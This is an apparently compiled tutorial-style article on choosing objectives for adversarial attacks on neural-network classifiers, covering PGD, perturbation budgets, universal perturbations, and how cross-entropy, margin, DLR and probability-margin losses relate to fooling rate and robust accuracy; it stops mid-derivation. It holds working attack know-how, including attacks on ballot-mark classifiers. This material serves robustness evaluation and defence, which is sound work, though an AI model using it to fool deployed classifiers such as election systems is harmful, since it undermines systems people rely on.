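# Choosing the objective in adversarial attacks on classifiers

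## What counts as a successful attack on a classifier?

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier err. The input may be a photograph, a speech recording or a film review. In photographs, the change is often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers run such attacks mainly to find out how easily a classifier can be made to err. The answer depends on two easily confused quantities, the objective and the success metric. The search raises or lowers the objective, while researchers report the success metric afterwards, usually as a share of inputs.

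### From input to label

A neural-network classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. A function known as softmax then turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

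The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so the label is cat. The margin is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Here it is 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. Suppose a slight change to the pixels then moves the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and −1.0. The probabilities become 0.433, 0.528 and 0.039, and the margin becomes +0.2. The label changes to dog because it depends only on which class has the highest logit, even though the classifier is only slightly more confident in dog than in cat.

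### The perturbation and its budget

The change to the input is the perturbation, $\delta$, and the classifier sees $x + \delta$. Its size must be limited, since otherwise an attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog. That limit is the budget, $\varepsilon$, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three measures widely used for images. The $L_0$ norm counts how many pixels differ. The $L_2$ norm is Euclidean length, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the three matches human perception.

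The budgets for the common image benchmarks are conventional. *VanillaBench* (2026), which draws on the RobustBench leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, lists an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images in ten classes. For ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, the $L_\infty$ budget is 4/255. Computers store brightness in these images on a scale from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps of brightness.

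Budgets in different norms allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, the $L_\infty$ budget, gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 just fits the $L_2$ budget but is about 16 times the $L_\infty$ budget.

Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on classifiers of seeds, food and AI-generated pictures, and reports the distortion at which the attack succeeds on 90% of the images. This result is a distance, whereas the result of an attack with a fixed budget is the share of inputs on which it succeeds.

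An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, the target class, so it is harder. The difficulty depends on the target. For example, it is probably easier to get an image of a cat classified as a dog than as a truck. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for three choices of target: one drawn at random from the wrong classes, the easiest for each image, and the hardest for each image.

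### How the search works

The standard search procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of robustness. It requires full access to the classifier's weights. With $L$ for the objective, $y$ for the true label and $x^{(s)}$ for the perturbed image after $s$ steps, the $L_\infty$ version is

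$$x^{(s+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(s)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(s)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The procedure first computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise $L$. It keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $L$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the budget, and brings any pixel outside the valid brightness range back inside it. Under an $L_2$ budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it has grown longer. The procedure then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. If the aim is to lower the objective, as when $L$ measures how far the output is from a target class, the plus sign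 becomes a minus. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one step, of size $\varepsilon$.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks that classify greyscale pictures of clothing, using 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the step size is $\alpha = 0.025$. The search starts from a random point within the budget, so a pixel whose original value is 0.40 might start at 0.46. If the gradient steps brighten the pixel, it goes to 0.485 and then to 0.51, which the projection cuts back to 0.50. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Twenty steps are ample, since eight can move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other.

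The random start matters because the objective has many local peaks and PGD climbs whichever is near. Durgule ran the attack from three starts and counted an image as broken if any of them worked. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks they found were far apart but had nearly the same objective value, which they took as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That was too optimistic as a general rule, because Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual objective.

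The budget can matter more than any of these settings. One of Durgule's networks, trained on images perturbed within a budget of 0.1, correctly classified 72.98% of the 10,000 test images when attacked at that budget, but only 8.35% at a budget of 0.2. This is one small architecture on one easy dataset, so the exact drop doesn't generalize, but a success figure is nearly useless without its budget.

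### One perturbation for each input, or one for all

PGD as described so far computes a separate perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such perturbations exist for ImageNet classifiers. The method goes through training images one at a time. Whenever the current $\delta$ fails to change an image's label, the method adds the smallest further change that would do so, then projects the result back into the budget. The perturbations were built from 10,000 images and tested on 50,000 others. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 10/255, a single perturbation changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on which of six convolutional networks it was made for.

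Later methods mostly replace the image-by-image pushes with gradient steps on the average loss over batches of images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and reaches an average of 95.92% on five networks with the same budget. These networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, are convolutional designs of the same generation as those of 2016, so the gain reflects a better attack on older networks. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) also cites examples of universal perturbations for text and audio classifiers.

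A third option is to train a second neural network, a generator, whose output is the perturbation. A generated perturbation may or may not depend on the input. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), the generator can receive either one fixed pattern of random noise, which produces a single universal perturbation, or the image itself, which produces a perturbation for that image. In both cases a scaling step keeps the output within the budget. Once trained, the generator needs no further gradients and produces a perturbation in milliseconds. Chaubey and colleagues describe a variant in which the generator receives a different random vector each time and so produces many universal perturbations.

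In universal attacks, it seems to matter little whether the perturbation is trained directly or through a generator. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* and found no significant difference in how many labels changed. The choice of loss mattered more.

### Why the attack cannot aim at misclassification itself

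PGD cannot use misclassification itself as the objective, scored 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. In the cat example, if the pixels change so that the logits for cat and dog move from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.6 and 1.4, the label is still cat and the objective is still 0. It stays at 0 until the two logits meet at 1.5, then jumps to 1 and stays there. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump, so at the original image PGD cannot use it to determine which way to change any pixel.

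An attack therefore optimises a surrogate loss, a differentiable substitute for the yes-or-no fact. The most common is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to a stated label, here the true one. It has a useful slope along the whole of the same path. The cross-entropy for cat rises from 0.35 to 0.64 while the label stays the same, and reaches 0.84 by the time the logits are 1.4 and 1.6 and the label has flipped. Carlini and Wagner make the same kind of replacement in their targeted attacks, because the condition that the label equal the target is too non-linear for existing optimisers to handle directly.

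*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that a perturbation that maximises a surrogate such as cross-entropy need not cause an error, even when the search has found the true maximum and another perturbation within the budget would cause one.

### The objective and the success metric

Zhang and colleagues use the average loss over the training images as the objective of their universal attack, but they measure success by the share of test images whose label changes. A few images with very large losses can raise the average without any more images changing label. Croce and Hein likewise plot the loss and the accuracy under attack as separate curves.

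Measuring an attack's success requires choosing a label to compare the classifier's new label with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three choices in the literature: the classifier's own label for the original input, the true label of the original input, and the true label of the perturbed input. The third is rarely measurable because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. All three are the same if the classifier labelled the original input correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Classifiers get some original inputs wrong, so the first two differ in practice.

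The classifier predicts the label $k(x)$ for an input $x$. There are $N$ inputs $x_i$, each with a true label $y_i$ and a perturbation $\delta_i$. In a universal attack, $\delta_i$ is the same for every $i$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first prediction was right:

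$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[k(x_i+\delta_i) \neq k(x_i)\right]$$

The misclassification rate compares the new label with the truth:

$$\text{misclassification rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[k(x_i+\delta_i) \neq y_i\right]$$

The targeted success rate is the share of a set $S$ of counted inputs that receive the target class $t$. Papers differ over what belongs in $S$, so they have to state it:

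$$\text{targeted success rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[k(x_i+\delta_i) = t\right]$$

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack and still gets right under it:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[k(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ k(x_i+\delta_i) = y_i\right]$$

Suppose an attack tries to make a classifier label five photographs of dogs and trucks as cats. After the attack, the classifier labels two of them as cats and a truck as a dog. It correctly labels another truck, which it had called a dog before the attack, and it still labels the last picture, a dog, correctly. Four labels changed, so the fooling rate is 80%. Three of the new labels are wrong, so the misclassification rate is 60%. Two of the five pictures received the target label, so the targeted success rate is 40%. Robust accuracy is 20%,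 because only the last dog was labeled correctly both before and after the attack.

In per-input tests, the attacker usually leaves alone any input that the classifier already gets wrong. Robust accuracy and the misclassification rate then add up to 100%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues follow this practice and also report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. On their definitions, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

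To interpret an attack's success rate, readers need to know what the objective rewarded during the search, which labels the perturbed inputs received, and which inputs the score left out.

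## What does each label-based loss reward?

The most common surrogate losses compare the classifier's output with a label, either the true one or the target class. PGD uses such a loss only through its gradient, and the chain rule splits that gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,\nabla_x z_j$$

The second factor, $\nabla_x z_j$, comes from the network and gives the pixel changes that would raise the logit of class $j$. The choice of loss affects a step only through the first factor, which gives each of the $K$ classes a weight. When the attack maximises the loss, it tries to raise the logits with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. The cat photograph, with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck, is the example throughout.

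### Cross-entropy

An untargeted attack maximises the cross-entropy of the true label $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_j$ is −1 if $j$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is $e^{z_j}$ divided by the sum, which is just the softmax probability $p_j$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}(y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]$$

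The weights on the logits are the probability vector minus the one-hot label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. For the cat photograph, the weights are −0.295 for cat, 0.260 for dog and 0.035 for truck. The attack lowers the cat logit and raises the other two. It pushes dog about seven times as hard as truck because the classifier already gives dog about seven times the probability.

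The positive weights add up to $1 - p_y$, so the gradient shrinks as the classifier grows more confident in the right answer. Multiplying all three logits by ten would leave the predicted label unchanged but shrink the weights for cat and dog to about −0.00005 and 0.00005.

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, a tiny gradient may not matter, since PGD keeps only the gradient's sign and moves the pixels just as far as it would with a large one. But if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, PGD has no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. One picture of a mark had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. In 32-bit arithmetic, softmax turned these into probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, the same as the one-hot label, so both weights were zero. A similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a nonzero gradient.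 For one network trained on clear-cut marks, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 pictures tested.

Rounding can also distort the gradient before it reaches zero. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rank the logits and rewrite the cross-entropy gradient as a weighted sum of differences between neighbours in the ranking. The difference between the top two decides the label, and for a correctly classified input its weight is $1 - p_y$. The smaller that weight, the larger the relative rounding error. To reduce this error, they rescale the logits using the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy.

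A targeted attack instead minimises the cross-entropy of the target class $t$, which is $-\log p_t$. Replacing $y$ with $t$ in the derivation gives the weights $p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = t]$. Since the attack moves against the gradient, it raises the target's logit and lowers all the others. If the target is truck, the weights are 0.705 for cat, 0.260 for dog and −0.965 for truck.

These targeted weights are much larger than the untargeted weights for the same photograph. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the targeted gradient changes during an attack. While the classifier is confident in some other class, the loss lowers that class's score and raises the target's at nearly full strength. The gradient weakens when no class has a high probability and approaches zero once the classifier is confident in the target.

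By contrast, the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is weakest at the start, when the classifier is confident and correct, and strongest after the attack has succeeded and the true class has almost no probability left. The loss also has no upper limit, so an attack can keep increasing it long after the label has changed.

### The margin

Write $m$ for the wrong class with the highest logit. The margin loss is then

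$$M = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y = z_m - z_y$$

and its weights are +1 for class $m$, −1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. For the cat photograph, the attack raises dog and lowers cat with equal weight and leaves truck alone. If truck overtook dog during the search, the +1 would move to truck. The weights are the same whether the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 or ten times those values, so confidence does not shrink them.

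The margin is closely related to cross-entropy. Subtracting the cross-entropy of the strongest wrong label from that of the true label gives

$$\mathrm{CE}(y) - \mathrm{CE}(m) = \left(-z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}\right) - \left(-z_m + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}\right) = z_m - z_y$$

Both terms contain the same logarithm of softmax's normalising sum, so it cancels. For the cat photograph, the cross-entropy is 0.35 for cat and 1.35 for dog, and the first minus the second is the margin of −1.0. The weights are constant because both cross-entropy gradients contain the same probability vector, which also cancels, leaving only the two one-hot labels.

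Maximising the margin therefore amounts to running an untargeted attack on the true class and a targeted attack on the strongest wrong class at once, as Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They also see a trade-off between the margin loss, which concentrates on one wrong class, and untargeted cross-entropy, which pushes toward all of them. Pushing toward every wrong class leaves more ways to cause a misclassification but makes it harder to concentrate on the best one.

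Unlike cross-entropy, the margin also has a sign that shows whether the attack has worked. It is a matter of convention whether an exact tie counts as a success. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, counts it as one by defining attack success as a margin of zero or more.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

The margin's reputation goes back to a 2016 comparison by Carlini and Wagner. Their targeted attack has no fixed budget and minimises the perturbation's size plus a constant $c$ times an objective $f$, which should be zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the target class. They tried seven versions of $f$ on 1,000 random cases from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 rounds of search for the best $c$ and 10,000 gradient steps for each value of $c$.

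The table gives each objective's success rate and the average $L_2$ size of its successful perturbations. The results are for the method used in the paper's final $L_2$ attack to keep pixels in range. The paper's formulas for $f_1$ and $f_5$ appear to contain misprints, so the table describes all seven objectives in words.

| Objective | Quantity | Success, random target | Size, random target | Success, hardest target | Size, hardest target |
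|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | Cross-entropy of the target | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| $f_2$ | Margin between probabilities, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| $f_3$ | Smoothed margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| $f_4$ | Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| $f_5$ | Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
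| $f_6$ | Margin between logits, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| $f_7$ | Smoothed margin between logits | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The small average perturbations of $f_2$ and $f_3$ are misleading because they cover only the successful attacks, and an objective that fails on four-fifths of the cases probably succeeds on the easy ones. With the other two ways of keeping pixels in range, $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ did better but still succeeded only 63% to 74% of the time on random targets.

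Carlini and Wagner attribute the problem to the constant $c$. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, so the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep further on. On the flat part, the search moves only if $c$ is enormous, and for $f_4$ the average $c$ was a million. Once the image reaches the steep part, the same $c$ makes the distance term negligible, and the search moves quickly toward the target, however large the perturbation becomes.

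This explains $f_4$ well, and the two probability margins, $f_2$ and $f_3$, are also nearly flat at the original image. It explains $f_1$ less well. Carlini and Wagner say that the gradient of $f_1$ is also tiny at the original image, but the logit weights of targeted cross-entropy are near their largest there. They also call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but in their table it never failed, and its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of $f_6$ on random targets. $f_5$, which is also a logarithm of the target's probability, did almost as well as $f_6$. The comparison is stronger evidence against using raw probabilities in this kind of attack than against cross-entropy.

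*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) later supported the choice of logits. In its tests on two small CIFAR-10 networks, the same attack with the logit margin succeeded every time. The paper warns that versions that use probabilities or cross-entropy can stall when the loss is zero, and it recommends logits because they mostly vary linearly, while the loss can vary exponentially.

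### What a cap does

The final version of Carlini and Wagner's objective adds a confidence cap, $\kappa$:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The attack minimises $f$, where $z$ stands for the logits of the perturbed image $x'$. With truck as the target, $f$ starts at 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 for the cat photograph. The weights are +1 for the strongest other class and −1 for the target until the target's logit leads all others by $\kappa$. From then on, the cap holds $f$ at $-\kappa$, so every weight is zero.

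In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the distance term is still active at that point, so the search then works only on shrinking the perturbation, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains for a cap of zero. Carlini and Wagner used $\kappa = 0$ by default, which tends to leave the image at the boundary between two labels. Rounding its pixels to the 256 brightness levels of a real image can then make the attack fail, and they repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident error, which they used to test whether an example made for one network also fools another.

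For an untargeted attack that maximises the margin, the equivalent is $\min(z_m - z_y,\, \kappa)$. Such a cap matters most for a universal perturbation, because the attack sums the gradients of many inputs to update the same pixels, and a larger gradient from one input reduces the relative influence of the others. Suppose that, under the current perturbation, a two-class classifier gets the first two of five images right and the other three wrong. The table shows the weight each loss places on each image's wrong-class logit.

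| Current margin | Cross-entropy | Margin without a cap | Margin capped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| 9.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

Cross-entropy puts only 14% of the total weight on the two images on which the attack has not yet succeeded, and two-thirds on the last two images, which the classifier already gets badly wrong. The plain margin puts 40% of the weight on the two images where the attack has not yet succeeded, and the capped margin puts all of it there. The gradient also depends on $\nabla_x z_j$, which differs from image to image, but the weights show which images each loss emphasises.

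A capped image can start contributing to the gradient again. The third image has a margin of only 0.2, so a step that helps with the first two might restore its correct label, and its weight would then return to 1 at the next step. Setting $\kappa = 1$ would keep it in the gradient until its margin reached 1, but the gradient would again include images that already count as successes.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

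The margin's weights do not depend on the scale of the logits, but its value does. Multiplying every logit by ten changes no label, yet it turns a margin of −1.0 into −10. Croce and Hein wanted a loss whose value does not depend on scale, because they had seen how badly scale can affect cross-entropy. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the cross-entropy gradient was zero at nearly every pixel, and dividing the logits by a constant restored it. They note that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause problems for the margin too.

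Their alternative, the difference-of-logits ratio or DLR, divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_m - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $m$ is again the strongest wrong class, $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest logit and $\pi_3$ is the class with the third highest. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive number multiplies both differences by that number, so their ratio stays the same. For the cat photograph, DLR is −1.0 / 3.0, or −0.33. With logits of 20, 10 and −10, it is −10 / 30, also −0.33.

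While the input is correctly classified, the true class is $\pi_1$ and the strongest wrong class $m$ is $\pi_2$. The weights are then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_y} = -\frac{z_m - z_{\pi_3}}{(z_y - z_{\pi_3})^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_m} = \frac{1}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{DLR}}{\partial z_{\pi_3}} = -\frac{z_y - z_m}{(z_y - z_{\pi_3})^2}$$

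and zero for any class below third place. For the cat photograph they are −0.22 for cat, 0.33 for dog and −0.11 for truck. Cross-entropy would raise the truck logit slightly and the margin would leave it alone, but DLR lowers it. Croce and Hein describe the effect as a bias toward points where the top two classes are nearly level and the third is behind. Those are points where the decision is close to changing.

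Multiplying the logits by ten makes these weights a tenth as large. It also makes the logits' gradients with respect to the pixels ten times as large, so the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't change.

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the input is correctly classified, because the true class's logit can't exceed the second-highest logit by more than it exceeds the third-highest. After an error, DLR is positive and reaches 1 when the true class falls to third place. With four or more classes, it can rise far above 1. If three wrong classes have logits of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 and the true class has 0, DLR is 25.

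A binary classifier has no third-largest logit, and using the second-largest instead would make the ratio −1 for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one. Any other loss that is unaffected by shifting and rescaling the logits has the same problem. Shifting and rescaling can turn any pair of unequal logits into any other pair in the same order, so such a loss can depend only on which logit is higher and, like misclassification itself, is constant except where the prediction changes.

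The ballot classifiers have only two classes, mark and no mark, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* dropped DLR's denominator and kept the numerator, the plain margin. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) did the same. Both papers still call the result a DLR loss, although it lacks the scale invariance that distinguishes DLR.

Croce and Hein also give a targeted version, $-(z_y - z_t)$ divided by $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$, which needs at least four classes. It is positive when the target's logit is higher than the true class's. The classifier is then wrong, but it may not output the target, since another class may have a higher logit than both.

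### The probability margin

Xie and colleagues proposed taking the margin between probabilities instead of logits:

$$\mathrm{PM} = \max_{i \neq y} p_i - p_y = p_m - p_y$$

Softmax preserves order, so this has the same sign as the logit margin, but it always lies between −1 and 1. Its weights are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{PM}}{\partial z_j} = p_m\left(\mathbf{1}[j = m] - p_j\right) + p_y\left(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]\right)$$

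The first bracket is the negative cross-entropy gradient for an attack targeting the strongest wrong class, and the second is the untargeted cross-entropy gradient. The logit margin's gradient adds the two with equal weight, while the probability margin's gradient weights the first by the probability of the wrong class and the second by the probability of the true class. For the cat photograph, the probability margin's gradient is −0.39 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.02 for truck, so the attack mainly lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit, and raises the truck logit only slightly.

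The weights approach zero at both extremes. The second term dominates when the classifier is confident and right, and the first dominates when it is confident and wrong, but in both cases the dominant term's bracket is close to zero. The weights are largest when the top two classes are nearly level. For the five images with two classes, the weights on the wrong-class logit would be 0.09, 0.47, 0.50, 0.04 and 0.00. The loss thus works like a soft cap on images that the attack has thoroughly fooled, but it also gives little weight to the first image, which the classifier still gets right by a wide margin.

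Carlini and Wagner used this same margin as $f_2$, and it failed on more than half of the random targets. Yet Xie and colleagues found that an attack built on it outperformed other single attacks. Carlini and Wagner had to balance the loss against distance with a single constant $c$, so the size of the gradient was critical. It matters much less in the later attack, which takes signed steps within a fixed budget. Xie and colleagues also tested networks trained to resist attacks. These networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones, so an attack is less likely to start on the flat part of the curve.

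### Reading success from the loss

The margin, DLR and the probability margin all change sign when the predicted label changes. Cross-entropy is never negative, so its value only partly indicates whether an input is misclassified. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives the bounds for $K$ classes. The cross-entropy of the true label is always below $\log K$ for a correctly classified input and at least $\log 2$ for a misclassified one. With ten classes, an input with a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 could therefore be either.

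An attacker without the true labels can replace $y$ with the classifier's prediction for the clean input. A positive margin then means that the predicted label has changed, and the fooling rate is the fraction of inputs for which this happens.

| Loss | Needs the true label? | Bounded? | Does its sign reveal success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy (maximised) | Yes | Below by 0, not above | No |
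| Targeted cross-entropy (minimised) | No, only the target class | Below by 0, not above | No, but a value under $\log 2$ means the target has more than half the probability |
| Margin (maximised) | Yes | No; a cap sets an upper limit of $\kappa$ | Yes, positive means an error; with $\kappa = 0$ it stops at zero |
| Carlini and Wagner's capped margin (minimised) | No, only the target class | Below by $-\kappa$, not above | Yes if $\kappa > 0$, negative means the target is reached; with $\kappa = 0$ it stops at zero |
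| DLR (maximised) | Yes | Between −1 and 0 before an error; no upper limit after one with four or more classes | Yes, positive means an error |
| Probability margin (maximised) | Yes | Between −1 and 1 | Yes, positive means an error |

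## Can an attack raise the loss without changing the label?

An attack can raise the loss without changing the label, even if the search finds the highest cross-entropy that its budget allows. For example, suppose a classifier has three classes, class 1 is correct, and the budget allows the outputs A and B.

| Output | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
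| Clean | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | −2.89 | 1 |
| A | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.08 | −0.03 | 1 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.73 | +0.06 | 2 |

A difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin for B is log(0.51/0.48), or 0.06.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy returns A and fails, while one that maximises the margin returns B and succeeds. More steps or random starts would not help the first attack, because A has the higher cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, which is lower in A. The label also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. In A they share it equally and neither overtakes class 1, but in B class 2 gets nearly all of it and overtakes class 1.

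### How far the loss and the label can diverge

Cross-entropy can be written in terms of the gaps between each wrong class's logit and the true one:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y) = \log\left(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\right)$$

The largest term in the sum is $e^M$, where $M$ is the margin. Each of the other terms lies between 0 and $e^M$, so

$$\log\left(1 + e^M\right) \le \mathrm{CE}(y) \le \log\left(1 + (K-1)\,e^M\right)$$

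At a margin of zero, the two bounds are $\log 2$ and $\log K$, the limits that Le and colleagues give for errors and correct predictions. The loss of a correct prediction can come close to $\log K$ if every wrong class is almost as probable as the correct one, and the loss of an error can come close to $\log 2$ if a single wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability. With three classes, a loss between 0.69 and 1.10 can come from either a correct prediction or an error. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, this range extends from 0.69 to 6.91, because the correct class can be the most probable with little more than a thousandth of the probability.

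An attack that pushes the cross-entropy above $\log K$ has certainly changed a correct label.

With two classes, the sum has only one term and both bounds equal $\log(1 + e^M)$. Cross-entropy then rises exactly when the margin rises, so for any single input the same perturbation maximises both.

### Why maximising an upper bound guarantees nothing

Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that cross-entropy, divided by $\log 2$, is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This same property makes cross-entropy suitable for training. The bound holds because cross-entropy is never negative and is at least $\log 2$ on every error.

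The scaled loss is an upper bound on the error, so training can reduce the error by lowering the loss. If the scaled loss averages 0.05, the classifier is wrong on at most 5% of the inputs. But an attacker who raises the loss doesn't necessarily raise the error, because the error can stay the same when its upper bound rises. Output A, for example, has a scaled loss of 1.56, which shows only that its error is at most 1.56. That would be true whether the classifier was right or wrong. The doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) restates this argument.

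Robey and colleagues conclude that training should keep minimising an upper bound on the error, such as cross-entropy, while the attack should maximise the margin over every allowed perturbation and every wrong class. They prove that maximising the margin this way is equivalent to maximising the error. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the perturbation that produces it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation causes one. The proof uses only the margin's sign, so it holds for any classifier. But it assumes that the search finds the true maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee on a neural network.

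### A counterexample with exact optima

The example with A and B assumed that the budget allowed those two outputs. Robey and colleagues also give a worked example in which the best perturbation for each objective can be calculated. The input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, and the classifier's three logits are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. At the input $(0, -1)$, the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The attacker may add any $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ with an $L_2$ length of at most 0.8, which changes the logits to $1 - \delta_2$, $-\delta_1$ and $\delta_1$.

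Increasing $\delta_2$ lowers the correct class. Changing $\delta_1$ raises one wrong class and lowers the other by the same amount. The cross-entropy is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\left(1 + \left(e^{\delta_1} + e^{-\delta_1}\right)e^{\delta_2 - 1}\right)$$

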